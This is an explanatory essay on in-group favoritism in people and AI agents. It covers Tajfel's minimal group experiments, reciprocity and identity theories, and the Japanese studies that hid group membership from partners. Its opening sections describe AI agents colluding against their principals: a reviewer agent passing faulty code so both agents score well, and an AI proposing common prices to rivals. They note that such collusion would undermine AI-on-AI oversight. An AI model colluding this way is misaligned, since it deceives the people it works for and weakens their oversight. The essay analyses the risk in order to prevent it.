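# Do AI agents favor each other because they expect to be repaid, and would hiding group membership prevent collusion?

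## The question and the experiments behind it

In-group favoritism is the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than members of another. It is easy to explain when a group has a shared history, a common enemy or goods to divide. But people also favor their own side in minimal groups, which psychologists form on an arbitrary basis, such as a preference between two painters, and whose members have no history or contact with one another. One explanation is that people value the group itself, and another is that they expect other members to repay them. Which explanation is right now matters in practice, because companies run AI agents in teams, and agents that favor one another may do so at the expense of the people they work for.

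### The minimal group experiments

Henri Tajfel, the Polish-born psychologist who devised the experiments, had a personal reason to study prejudice. According to The Legacy of European Social Psychology's *Tajfel, Henri*, he survived the Second World War in prisoner-of-war camps and came home to find nearly all his friends and family dead. He set out to supplement a theory that attributed hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest. The best evidence for that theory came from holiday camps, where the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put boys into competing teams and saw earlier friendships between boys on opposing teams dissolve.

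Tajfel wanted to know whether belonging to a group was enough by itself to cause bias. Brown (1995), in *Prejudice*, describes an earlier test by Rabbie and Horwitz, who labeled Dutch schoolchildren "green" or "blue" in 1969 and found at first that the labels alone did not affect how the children rated one another. Bias appeared only when a coin toss gave one group new radios and the other none. A follow-up with more children did find some effect of the label alone.

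Tajfel presented his results to a general audience in Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* in 1970, and Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the full account a year later. The participants were schoolboys of 14 and 15. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the first experiment had 64 boys from one school who already knew each other. In one version, the boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen. In another, they chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy in private that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", or that he was in the Klee or the Kandinsky group. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the experimenters assigned the groups at random, though the boys believed their answers had determined them.

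Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other participants at a time. The booklet identified recipients only by code number and group, so he could not pick out his friends. He could not award himself money, and his own pay depended on what the other boys awarded him, which he could not see or influence.

Every page of the booklet showed a matrix, two rows of numbers, and the boy had to choose one column. The upper number went to one recipient and the lower number to the other. One matrix, which Brown reproduces, had thirteen columns. These are six of them, as a boy in the Kandinsky group would have seen them when one recipient came from each group:

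| Kandinsky recipient gets | Klee recipient gets | Kandinsky lead | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| 8 | 3 | +5 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |

A boy who wanted the most for his own side would choose 19 and 25. That choice also takes the most money from the experimenters, but it gives the Klee recipient more than the Kandinsky recipient. A boy who wanted equality would choose 13 and 13. The last line's only advantage is that it puts the Kandinsky recipient six points ahead of the Klee recipient, though he gets 7 when he could have had 19.

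The average choice of the Kandinsky boys fell between 13/13 and 12/11. They gave up six or seven points that a member of their own group could have received, which left him level with the other group's member or one point ahead. In a different matrix, where the two payments always added up to 23, the average boy gave his own side 13 or 14 and the other side 9 or 10. The open textbook by Lumen Learning illustrates the finding with a boy who prefers 8 for his own side and 3 for the other to 13 for each. Such a choice was possible, but the average choice was much more moderate.

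With only one matrix, an average so close to equality could come from fairness alone. Each boy was therefore also given the matrix with the groups swapped, so that his own side's payments ran from 25 down to 1 and the other side's from 19 down to 7. In the swapped version, the largest payment to his own group, the largest total and his group's largest lead are all in the same column, 25/19. A boy who cares only about equality picks 13/13 both times. One who cares only about his own group's income picks the column that pays it most both times, and one who cares only about the lead picks 25/19 in the swapped version and 7/1 in the original. Psychologists measure how far a participant's choice shifts between the two versions and call the result a pull score. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* (Zuo, Chen and Zhao, 2018) used the same matrix and scored pull on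 a scale from −12 to 12. For the three hypothetical boys, the pull of the lead against the group's own income would be 0, 0 and 12.

The real boys mixed these motives. The abstract of *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971) reports that the total paid out had no significant effect on their choices. Profit for their own group had some effect, but trying to maximize the difference between the groups, even when this required a sacrifice, had the clearest effect. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) adds that fairness also influenced choices. It also reports that when both recipients on a page came from the same group, participants came closer to the largest total if that group was their own, although generosity to the other group would have cost their own group nothing.

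This was surprising because the design had excluded several ordinary motives for favoritism. The groups had no quarrel and nothing to compete for. The boys did not know who their fellow members were, and a boy gained no money for himself by favoring his group. Even a shared taste in painting was not necessary. Billig and Tajfel found the same favoritism in 1973 when they told participants that the groups were assigned at random.

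Critics objected that if a booklet asks people to divide money between two strangers and mentions only their groups, participants may conclude that they are supposed to use the groups. Blank (1997), in *Cooperative Participants Discriminate (Not Always)*, tested a version of this objection by giving the labels another use. Half of the participants had to recall, every few pages, what they had awarded and to which group. On a seven-column matrix similar to the one above, the pull toward the group's own profit was 1.1 in the standard procedure and 0.2 with the memory task; the pull toward a lead was 0.7 and 0.2. Each condition had only 24 people, and a second type of matrix gave less clear results, so the study is more a reason for caution about labels than a refutation. Tajfel and Turner had already answered the general objection by pointing out that participants' reports after the sessions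 revealed no common idea of how they ought to behave, and that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis. Even if a mere hint about groups is enough, that doesn't explain why the hint brings out competition so much more easily than fair division.

The basic effect has held up since. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favoritism toward minimal groups in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied across societies. Researchers have disputed its cause. In the original experiments, the boys could not pay themselves and relied on one another for money. According to *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* (Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues, 2016), Rabbie and two co-authors argued that because of this dependence, members of a minimal group may have favored their own group because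 they expected it to favor them in return.

### Four games

To separate the explanations, later researchers replaced the booklets with simple games in which they could control who depended on whom.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who cannot reward or punish the decision. Players show favoritism if they give more to members of their own group than to others.

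In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each has 10 coins and can either keep them (defect) or pass them to the other player (cooperate), and the experimenter doubles any coins passed. If both pass, each ends with 20, and if both keep, each ends with 10. If only one passes, that player ends with nothing and the other ends with 30. Keeping pays better whatever the other player does, so a purely selfish player has no reason to pass.

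The sequential prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs, but one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The first player may cooperate in the hope that this partner will cooperate in return. The second player already knows the outcome of either choice, so the only reason to defect is to get a higher payoff.

Trust matters more in the stag hunt. Two hunters choose separately between stag, which they can catch only together, and hare, which either can catch alone. If a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and a failed stag hunt 0, a hunter who is confident that the other will hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, expecting the other player to cooperate is by itself a selfish reason to cooperate.

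### Who knows what

Expected repayment depends on what the partner knows, so the experiments vary knowledge as well as payoffs. Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, both belong to the Klee group. If Ann knows Ben's group but he does not know hers, the knowledge is one-sided, and Ben cannot recognize her gift as a favor from a fellow member. If each knows the other's group, the knowledge is mutual. But Ann may not know that Ben knows her group, and then she has no more reason to count on his goodwill than in the one-sided case.

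Ann's group is common knowledge in the strict sense only if Ann knows that Ben knows it, Ben knows that Ann knows this, Ann knows that he does, and so on without end. In a standard illustration, two generals can win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends a time. The second sends a confirmation but cannot be sure that it arrived, so the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. However many messengers get through, the generals never reach common knowledge of the time. A public announcement creates common knowledge because everyone who hears it also sees everyone else hearing it.

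Experimenters use the term "common knowledge" more loosely. In their common knowledge condition, both partners know each other's group, and each knows that the other knows. The instructions establish only these first few levels of knowledge and leave participants to infer the rest. In the unilateral knowledge condition, which some papers call private knowledge, the person deciding knows the partner's group and knows that the partner does not know the decider's. The first few levels may well be enough for studying repayment, because a person who hopes for a favor in return mainly needs to believe that the partner knows they share a group.

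### Agents, principals and collusion

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own. A language-model agent combines a language model with software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results to it as text, and repeats this until the task is done. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "agent" only for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and admit that the boundary is not always clear. They use "principal" for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts.

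An agent typically knows about another agent only from its own input. Its prompt, which holds its instructions and background, may give the other agents' names, roles, developer, or group. Its input may also include messages from other agents, as well as logs and shared files that record what they did earlier. Whoever runs the system writes or filters much of this material. An operator can therefore create something like the common knowledge condition by putting the same statement about membership in two agents' prompts and adding that both have received it, or the unilateral condition by telling only one of them. However, the operator can't fully control what agents learn about each other, since an agent may still draw conclusions from how another one writes or acts.

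A single principal often has good reason to run several agents. Hammond and colleagues mention tasks with parts that must be done separately and at the same time, tasks too complex for one agent, and wanting a backup if one agent fails. Such agents are normally meant to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues use a general definition of collusion as secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of someone else, and for AI systems they extend it to any cooperation that people do not want. The familiar case is price-fixing among sellers, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model proposed common prices to rival agents. Price-fixing harms customers, and the selling agent's own principal may even profit.

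When agents share a principal, collusion means cooperation that benefits the agents, or raises their task scores, against the principal's interests or instructions. For example, if one agent writes software and another reviews it, the principal wants them to exchange information about the code, but doesn't want the reviewer to pass faulty work so that both appear to have succeeded. This definition doesn't require a secret pact. Hammond and colleagues point out that intent can be hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems, and that two agents' decisions can line up because of a common cause, without any message between them. They also warn that several methods for keeping AI safe, including using one system to oversee another, rely on the systems not cooperating.

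An operator worried about collusion might try to hide group membership. Hiding it completely would prevent group favoritism whatever the motive, but this is hard to do among agents that work together for long. The possible explanations for favoritism lead to different predictions when an agent can tell that its partner belongs to its group but the partner cannot tell the same about it. If the agent favors its group because it expects repayment, the favoritism should disappear, because a partner who cannot recognize a fellow member has no reason to return the favor. If the favoritism comes from identity, or from a habit the model picked up from human writing, it should continue unchanged.

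## What each explanation predicts

A person may help a fellow member because they want that member to do well, or because they expect to be repaid somehow. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, use this distinction to sort the research. They class the social identity account as mainly about preferences (what people want) and bounded generalized reciprocity as mainly about beliefs (what people expect others to do). People may also favor their group simply because they see, or assume, that its other members do.

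### Valuing the group

Tajfel and Turner define social identity as the parts of a person's self-image that come from the social categories they feel they belong to. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, and therefore of the groups that are part of their self-image. People judge their group by comparing it with others, so they try to put it ahead on some scale that both sides value. In the booklet experiments, money was the only scale available, which would explain why boys accepted less money for their own group in order to get more than the other group.

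This reasoning applies only when people have made the membership part of their self-image, not merely been labeled by others, and when the other group is worth comparing with their own. Tajfel and Turner cite an experiment by Turner and Brown in which children divided payments between their own group and another. The children discriminated more when the other group's performance was relevant to a comparison with theirs, although their financial interest was the same either way.

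Research on economic games mostly uses a simpler version of the account. Everett and colleagues explain that as people come to see themselves as interchangeable examples of their group, they distinguish less between their own welfare and that of other members. A gain for a fellow member then counts partly as their own. This concern for a fellow member differs from wanting a lead over the other group. In the thirteen-column matrix, someone with the first motive would choose 19/25, and someone with the second would choose 7/1. Both motives belong to the social identity account, but only concern for the other's payoff gives a definite prediction when two members of one group play a game with no outsider present.

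### Expecting something back

Tajfel and Turner saw no rational link between favoritism in the booklets and a participant's own economic interest. Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989), in *Social identity theory*, argued instead that participants were rationally trying to earn as much as possible, not seeking a positive identity. They added that groups seemed to pursue their economic interest more effectively after a discussion than their members had individually beforehand, as one would expect if the choices were calculated.

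However, the objection doesn't fully explain why a boy would favor his own side. He could not influence what the others awarded him, so if the other Kandinsky boys favored their own side, he profited whether or not he did the same. Self-interest explains his generosity only if he believed, rightly or wrongly, that he would receive more if he favored his own side.

Bounded generalized reciprocity, a theory that the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed with Jin and Kiyonari in 1999, accounts for that belief. In a direct exchange, the person who receives something gives something back to the giver. In a generalized exchange, the return comes from someone else. In *The group heuristic*, Yamagishi gives the example of rotating credit associations, whose members pay regularly into a fund that goes to a different member each time. The theory holds that people assume such a system exists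 inside any group they belong to and stops at its boundary. This assumption can be self-fulfilling. If members favor one another because they expect to receive favors, then favors do circulate inside the group, and a person who takes part does better than one who doesn't.

The theory has two versions. Under the expectation hypothesis, people cooperate with a fellow member because they expect that member to cooperate in the present game, which makes cooperating seem safe. Under the reputation hypothesis, they cooperate because of what other members will do later. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, describe cooperation with fellow members as an investment in a good name. They suggest that people make this investment by default because losing one's reputation does more harm than missing a chance to take advantage of someone. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010),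 in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, explain why people don't make the same investment with strangers. Fellow members tell one another how a person has behaved, but what a stranger knows is unlikely to reach anyone that person will deal with later. A kind act is therefore rewarded only if members can see it and recognize the giver as one of their own.

Neither version easily explains why anyone would choose 7 for a fellow member and 1 for an outsider in Tajfel's matrix. A boy who hoped for repayment should have given his fellow member as much as he could, and nobody would repay him for keeping money from an outsider. This favors the social identity account, but only to the extent that the boys pursued a lead over the other group, and their average choice was close to equality.

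### Following the group

Tajfel originally proposed a third explanation. In 1970 he suggested that people discriminate because they have learned a general norm of how to behave toward other groups. He and Turner dropped the idea when they wrote up the identity account, but Iacoviello, Kulich and Spears revived it in *A normative perspective of discrimination in the minimal group paradigm* (2023). They argue that participants wonder how a good group member would act, assume that the other members want them to favor the group, and comply. In earlier studies, reported in *Playing to the gallery*, Iacoviello and Spears found less favoritism among participants who imagined the reaction of an outside body that valued equality.

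*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) proposes a related explanation, that AI agents copy the behavior they have seen in their group and extend it to strangers with the same label. The stronger models disregard the label when an individual's own record contradicts what it suggests. This is norm conformity in the strict sense, because the agents follow what the group does, whereas Iacoviello and colleagues' participants follow what they think the group wants. The difference matters in a newly formed minimal group, whose members have not yet done anything to copy, so any norm must come from earlier experience or, for a language model, from training.

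Norms also overlap with reputation. Everett and colleagues point out that people may follow a norm because they know the consequences of breaking it. Someone who conforms for that reason should stop once nobody can find out, while someone who copies the group out of habit, or takes its behavior as a guide to what is right, should continue.

### A worked example

People often cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even though defecting pays more. To explain this, Yamagishi and his colleagues propose that people who face a fellow group member treat the game as an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. Imagawa et al. (2026) trace the idea to Pruitt and Kimmel, who argued in 1977 that cooperation requires both a goal of mutual cooperation and an expectation that the partner will cooperate. Membership in the same group is supposed to supply both.

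The following numbers are invented for illustration. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 (the temptation, T). Two cooperators get 3 each (the reward, R), two defectors get 1 each (the punishment, P), and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). The next two columns show how these outcomes might feel to a player who attaches a premium of 3 to mutual cooperation, and to a player who adds the partner's payoff, weighted by *w*, to their own.

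| Player's choice / partner's choice | Money | With a premium of 3 | With weight *w* on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 6 | 3 + 3*w* |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 0 | 5*w* |
| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *w* |

If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the player with the premium gets an average of 6*p* by cooperating and 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better when 6*p* > 4*p* + 1, which means *p* > 0.5.

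If the player puts the partner's chance of cooperating at 0.7 under common knowledge, cooperating is worth 4.2 and defecting 3.8, so the player cooperates. If the player lowers the estimate to 0.4 under unilateral knowledge, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so the player defects. The player wants mutual cooperation just as much in both cases; only the expectation differs. The same threshold shows how a group's trust can sustain itself. If all members put the chance above 0.5, they all cooperate, and if they all put it below 0.5, they all defect, so either expectation is confirmed by the group's own behavior.

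A player who cares about the partner's payoff gives it some weight *w*. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, so *w* must be above two thirds. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 5*w* exceeds 1 + *w*, so *w* need only be above one quarter. A player whose *w* exceeds two thirds therefore does best by cooperating whatever the partner does, so the player does not need to estimate *p* and cooperates under both kinds of knowledge.

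A player who gives the partner's payoff a weight between one quarter and two thirds prefers to cooperate with a defector, because the 4 the partner gains outweighs the 1 the player loses. But the same player prefers to defect against a cooperator, because the 2 the player gains outweighs the 3 the partner loses once that loss is weighted. So the more the player expects the partner to cooperate, the less reason the player has to cooperate. With a weight of 0.45, for example, the player would defect when *p* is 0.7 and cooperate when it is 0.4, the opposite of what reciprocity predicts. If cooperation falls when the partner does not know the player's group, a moderate concern for the partner's payoff therefore can't explain it.

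The result in the example also depends heavily on exactly how the game changes in the player's mind. In the assurance game as Imagawa et al. define it, defecting against a cooperator brings the lowest payoff of all, whereas in the example it still brings 5. If the 5 also fell to 0, cooperating would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded one in seven, and the player would go on cooperating at 0.4. The theory therefore works only if the premium is large enough to outweigh temptation, but enough temptation or risk remains for expectations to matter. Imagawa et al. note that researchers who varied the partner's knowledge assumed this change in the player's view of the game without testing it.

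Using this game to compare the theories raises another problem. The premium is itself a preference, and people are supposed to hold it especially toward fellow members. So under bounded generalized reciprocity, too, membership changes what people want, but that change is not enough without trust.

Some versions of the identity account also predict nearly the same behavior as the rival explanation. *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2008) describes a model by the sociologist Brent Simpson in which shared membership reduces greed but not fear. Greed is the wish to exploit a cooperator, here to get 5 instead of 3, and fear is the worry about ending up with 0 when defecting would have brought 1. Suppose identity makes exploiting a fellow member so unpleasant that the payoff of 5 is worth only 2 to the player. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* and defecting 2*p*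 + (1 − *p*), so the threshold is again 0.5. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, this player would behave exactly like the one with the premium.

### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each explanation predicts will happen to favoritism when only one feature of the situation changes. "Continues" means people still treat fellow members better than outsiders.

| Situation | Social identity | Expectation hypothesis | Reputation hypothesis | Norm conformity |
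|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The partner does not know one's group | Continues | Disappears | Disappears | Continues |
| (b) Nobody can repay, directly or indirectly | Continues | Disappears | Disappears | Continues |
| (c) The partner has already cooperated | Continues | Disappears, unless the premium applies only to members | Continues if members can identify the giver | Continues |
| (d) Nobody will learn what one chose | Continues | Continues | Disappears | Continues |
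| (e) One has seen one's group favor outsiders | Continues, perhaps weaker | Disappears | Depends on what members reward | Reverses |

Hiding one's group from the partner (a) can distinguish both forms of reciprocity from identity and norm conformity, but only in a game where players have no reason to fear the partner's choice. That is why Yamagishi and Mifune used the dictator game in 2008. The recipient's choice cannot hurt the dictator, so Simpson's model predicts extra generosity toward fellow members whether or not the recipient knows the dictator's group. In Yamagishi's theory, people give to fellow members to gain entry into the group's system of exchange, which works only if the recipient can recognize the giver as a member. His theory therefore predicts no extra generosity when the dictator's group is hidden. If favoritism persists in this condition, the result can't show whether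 people value the group or are following a norm.

Under common knowledge, an ordinary dictator game does not fulfil condition (b), even though the recipient has no move to make. Everett and colleagues say that in principle the game leaves no role for beliefs about repayment, but the reputation hypothesis still predicts favoritism in it, because some other member might return the favor or because the dictator acts out of a habit that is usually rewarded. The expectation hypothesis does not predict favoritism there, because it concerns only the partner's next choice. A dictator game in which both players know each other's group can therefore separate the two versions of reciprocity, but favoritism in it does not refute the theory as a whole.

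When the partner has already moved (c), the player knows what the partner chose. In the worked example, a cooperating partner makes *p* equal to 1, and the player with the premium compares 6 with 5 and cooperates. If the player feels that premium toward everyone, members and outsiders get the same treatment. If the player feels it only toward members, favoritism continues without any expectation. A partner who has already defected would give a sharper test. The player with the premium can no longer get it, so they compare 0 with 1 and defect, while a player who gives the partner's payoff a weight of 0.7 compares 3.5 with 1.7 and still cooperates. Everett and colleagues cite work by Batson and Ahmad in which people led to feel empathy cooperated more often even with partners they knew had defected.

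Secrecy (d) is the best test of the reputation hypothesis. If two players choose simultaneously and each knows the other's group, anonymity gives neither a reason to revise their guess about what the other will do, so the expectation hypothesis predicts no change. But a desire to look good to other members depends on an audience. The prediction for norms is less certain than it looks in the table, because people who try to be good group members may imagine the group's reaction even when they are alone.

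Only the last row clearly separates norm conformity from identity. After watching fellow members favor outsiders, a member who follows the group should start doing the same, while one who values the group should keep favoring it, though perhaps less strongly. Expected repayment also predicts a change, since members who give to outsiders have less to give to one another. It could predict a full reversal, with members favoring outsiders, if the outsiders favor them in return. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to combine (e) with (b) by showing the group's behavior before a decision that nobody can repay. Only conformity would then predict a reversal.

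Defenders of each account can also explain away an unfavorable result. Yamagishi and Mifune hold that people use the reputation strategy by default, unless it obviously will not work. If favoritism persists when repayment is impossible, a defender can say that participants did not realize repayment was impossible. Researchers can limit this defense by checking whether participants understood the rules and measuring what they expected from the partner. Tajfel and Turner require that members define themselves as a group and that others also define them as one, so a defender of the identity account might argue that shared identity is weaker when a partner doesn't recognize a fellow member. That argument is hard to reconcile with Tajfel's experiments, in which the boys favored their own group without knowing who else belonged to it.

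If hiding one's group removed only half of the favoritism, both kinds of motive could contribute to it. An average would not show whether each person had both motives or different people had different ones.

### Favoritism from shared reputations

Favoritism can also arise among individuals who have none of these motives. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models a large population divided into groups. Each round randomly pairs a donor with a recipient, who belongs to the donor's group with probability *θ*. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. Donors help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, regardless of group.

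Reputations, however, stay inside groups. Each group has one observer, who watches the donor's choice, marks the donor as good or bad, and shares the verdict with that group only. Observers make independent mistakes with a small probability *μ*, so two groups may hold different opinions of the same person. All observers use the same rule, and they apply it equally to members and outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda compared three rules:

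- Under image scoring, helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the recipient is.
- Under simple standing, only refusing to help a good person earns a bad reputation.
- Under stern judging, refusing a good person and helping a bad person both earn a bad reputation.

Their formulas give the following rates of helping if observers err 1% of the time and half of all encounters take place within a group:

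| Rule | Help for own group | Help for other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 97% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |

The gap between the two columns is *μ*/*θ* under simple standing, so it stays small unless encounters within the group are rare. Under stern judging it is ½ − *μ*, however often the groups meet. An observer using stern judging approves of a donor only if the donor's action fits the observer's own opinion of the recipient. Within a group, donor and observer always agree about the recipient because they share one set of reputations. But once a mistake leads two groups to disagree about somebody, a donor who acts correctly by one group's opinion looks bad to the other, so the groups then disagree about the donor too. Eventually, a group's opinion of outsiders is no better than chance. Simple standing is more forgiving because an outsider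 can always regain a good reputation by helping.

To test whether such populations would last, Nakamura and Masuda introduced a few individuals who always helped or never did. Under image scoring, those who always helped could spread. Populations using simple standing resisted the newcomers if *b*/*c* was between 1 and 1/(1 − *θ*). Those using stern judging resisted them if *b*/*c* was above 1/*θ* and there were very many groups. When half of all encounters are inside the group, *b*/*c* must therefore be between 1 and 2 for simple standing and above 2 for stern judging. An earlier model by one of the two researchers produced stable favoritism only with a double standard, such as disapproval of anyone who helped outsiders.

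Nakamura and Masuda's model can't explain the original minimal group experiments, in which the boys knew nothing about anyone's past conduct. It is more relevant to AI agents whose teams keep separate logs of how other agents have behaved. Such a team might trust its own members and distrust outsiders only because it has different information about them, not because it is attached to the group or expects repayment. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent identical records for a fellow member and an outsider. Under the model, the favoritism would then disappear, while an agent that valued its group would still prefer the member.

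## Human experiments that removed the chance of being repaid

In Tajfel's experiments, each boy's pay depended on what the others awarded him. From the early 1990s, Toshio Yamagishi and co-authors in Japan ran experiments that removed this dependence, or hid the participant's group from the partner, to see whether the favoritism would disappear.

### Removing the dependence

Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, compared people whose own reward depended on other participants with people whose reward did not. The favoritism disappeared among those who could give but had nothing to gain from anyone's gratitude. Under the social identity account, it should have remained, because these participants still belonged to a group and could still put it ahead.

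Karp and colleagues attributed the favoritism in the ordinary version to mistaken self-interest. They argued that because participants depended on one another, they acted as if favoring their group could influence what they themselves received, which it could not.

Jin, Yamagishi and Kiyonari tested this explanation in two experiments in *Bilateral dependency and the minimal group paradigm* (1996). The first again found favoritism only among people whose own rewards depended on others. The second found it only among participants who had an illusion of control, the feeling that one can influence something one actually cannot.

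Rabbie and his co-authors had argued that participants were trying to earn as much as possible, and this result supplies the belief that was missing from their argument. A boy in the Kandinsky group might think, "If I favor our side, the others will too." This prediction is reasonable, since the others are in the same position and may well reason as he does, but he would be wrong to think that his choice causes theirs. The second experiment, however, compared people who felt the illusion with people who did not, and they may have differed in other ways. Someone who had favored the group for another reason might have justified the choice by saying that it would pay off.

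Removing the dependence may also change more than the chance of repayment. People who rely on one another for money share a common fate, which could make an arbitrary group feel more like a real one. A cleaner test would keep the dependence and change only what the partner knows.

### Hiding the group from the partner

In *Group heuristics in social dilemma*, Jin and Yamagishi (1997) had 78 people play a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own minimal group or of the other group. People favored their own group when both players knew each other's group (common knowledge). When the partner did not know which group they belonged to (unilateral knowledge), they did not cooperate significantly more with a fellow member than with an outsider, according to Imagawa et al.

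Jin and Yamagishi concluded that the result ruled out three other explanations: the social identity account, a feeling of closeness to fellow members, and a stereotype of them as more honest or cooperative than other people. All three depend on what the participant knows about the partner, which was the same in both conditions. A stereotype could also lead participants to expect cooperation, but a partner who is generally cooperative would cooperate whether or not they knew the participant's group. The participants seem to have expected only that members would be good to people they recognized as members.

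Kiyonari repeated the finding in 2002 with 73 participants. In that experiment, expecting the partner to cooperate was not enough to make people cooperate more. Imagawa et al. take this as support for the view that people also need a goal of mutual cooperation.

The manipulation doesn't show where the expectation comes from. Imagawa et al. point out that people might trust a partner simply for being a fellow member, or only because both players know they share a group and therefore see the game as one in which cooperating is best. A partner who doesn't know the participant's group can't see the game that way, so the unilateral condition removes the second source of trust and makes the first useless.

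The order of moves also matters. Yamagishi and Kiyonari reported in 2000 that people favored their group when both players chose at the same time, but not when the participant moved first and the partner would see that move before responding. Someone who moves first can hope that any partner will return a cooperative move, so assumptions about how group members behave add little. This result fits the expectation hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than the knowledge manipulation, because the gap between members and outsiders can also shrink when people who value their group cooperate with outsiders in the hope of a direct return.

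### When the partner has already cooperated

Simpson (2006), in *Social Identity and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, challenged the expectation hypothesis with a more precise version of the identity account, in which people who identify with a group try to maximize the group's total outcome and keep its members' outcomes equal. In Simpson's model, shared membership therefore reduces greed but not fear.

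The payoffs from the earlier worked example show why. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives both of them 3, while defecting gives the player 5 and the partner 0. Cooperating therefore serves both of the group member's aims, since it produces a larger total (6 instead of 5) and an equal split. If the partner defects, the aims conflict. Cooperating still produces a larger total (5 instead of 2), but the partner gets all of it, while defecting gives each of them 1. Identity therefore gives the player a clear reason to cooperate with a cooperator, but not with a defector.

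The second mover in a sequential prisoner's dilemma provides a direct test. If the first mover has already cooperated, the second might defect out of greed but not out of fear of being exploited. Simpson found that such second movers still favored their own group, and the paper's two experiments supported this version of the identity account overall. This result is hard to reconcile with the expectation hypothesis. The second movers already knew what their partner had done, so different expectations of members and outsiders could not explain why they treated them differently.

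Yamagishi and his colleagues answered with the reputation hypothesis, which holds that even if a second mover doesn't need to guess the partner's choice, they may still care about getting a bad reputation in the group. Yamagishi and Mifune tested it in a dictator game in 2008. Contrary to Simpson's model, dictators were more generous to fellow group members only when the recipient knew the dictator's group.

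*Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity* (2010), by Horita and Yamagishi, came closer to Simpson's test. All 89 participants were second movers in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the first mover had cooperated fully. They favored their own group only when the first mover knew which group they belonged to.

This is the hardest result in the series for the identity account to explain. The partner had already acted, so neither fear nor expectation could influence the participant's choice, and participants in both conditions knew whether their partner was a fellow member. Gratitude does not explain the result well either. Under common knowledge, an outsider who cooperated did so knowing that the participant was from the other group, which if anything deserved more thanks than cooperation from a fellow member. The result is compatible with Simpson's finding, provided that the partners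 in Simpson's experiments knew the second mover's group.

But nobody can acquire a reputation in a one-shot game between anonymous strangers, so the reply works only if people protect their reputations out of habit, as Yamagishi holds. The theory then no longer requires a real chance of repayment, only a situation that resembles one in which repayment is possible. Researchers have to find out by experiment which features create that resemblance.

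### A picture of eyes

Mifune and colleagues tried to produce favoritism by showing people a picture of eyes, as a sign that they were being watched. They used only the unilateral knowledge condition, in which the 2008 dictator game had produced no favoritism. If people protect their reputation mainly inside their group, the eyes should make them more generous to fellow members but not to outsiders.

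In the first experiment, 84 first-year students at Hokkaido University each received 900 yen, then about $8, and chose whether to give the recipient 100, 300 or 450 yen. The computer in each student's cubicle displayed a drawing of eyes in kabuki-style makeup from a Tokyo crime-prevention poster. The button for calling the experimenter was directly below the eyes, so that students would look at them whenever they used it. Each student peeled a label with the group's name off the decision sheet and its envelope, so that it was clear the recipient would never learn the giver's group.

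| Amount given | To a fellow member | To an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 10 students | 14 students |
| 300 yen | 5 students | 10 students |
| 450 yen (equal split) | 27 students | 18 students |

The average gift was therefore about 349 yen to a fellow member and 298 yen to an outsider. The evidence for a real difference is weak. Equal splits were more common with fellow members, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty), and a comparison of all three options found no significant difference (p = 0.26). The experiment also had no condition without eyes.

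In the second experiment, 80 of the 142 students saw either the kabuki eyes or a drawing of the Egyptian eye of Horus, and the other 62 saw a photograph of a green field. They could divide the 900 yen however they liked, in steps of 10 yen. Students who saw eyes gave significantly more to fellow members than to outsiders (p = 0.02), while those who saw the field did not (p = 0.55). The difference between the two conditions was also significant (p = 0.04).

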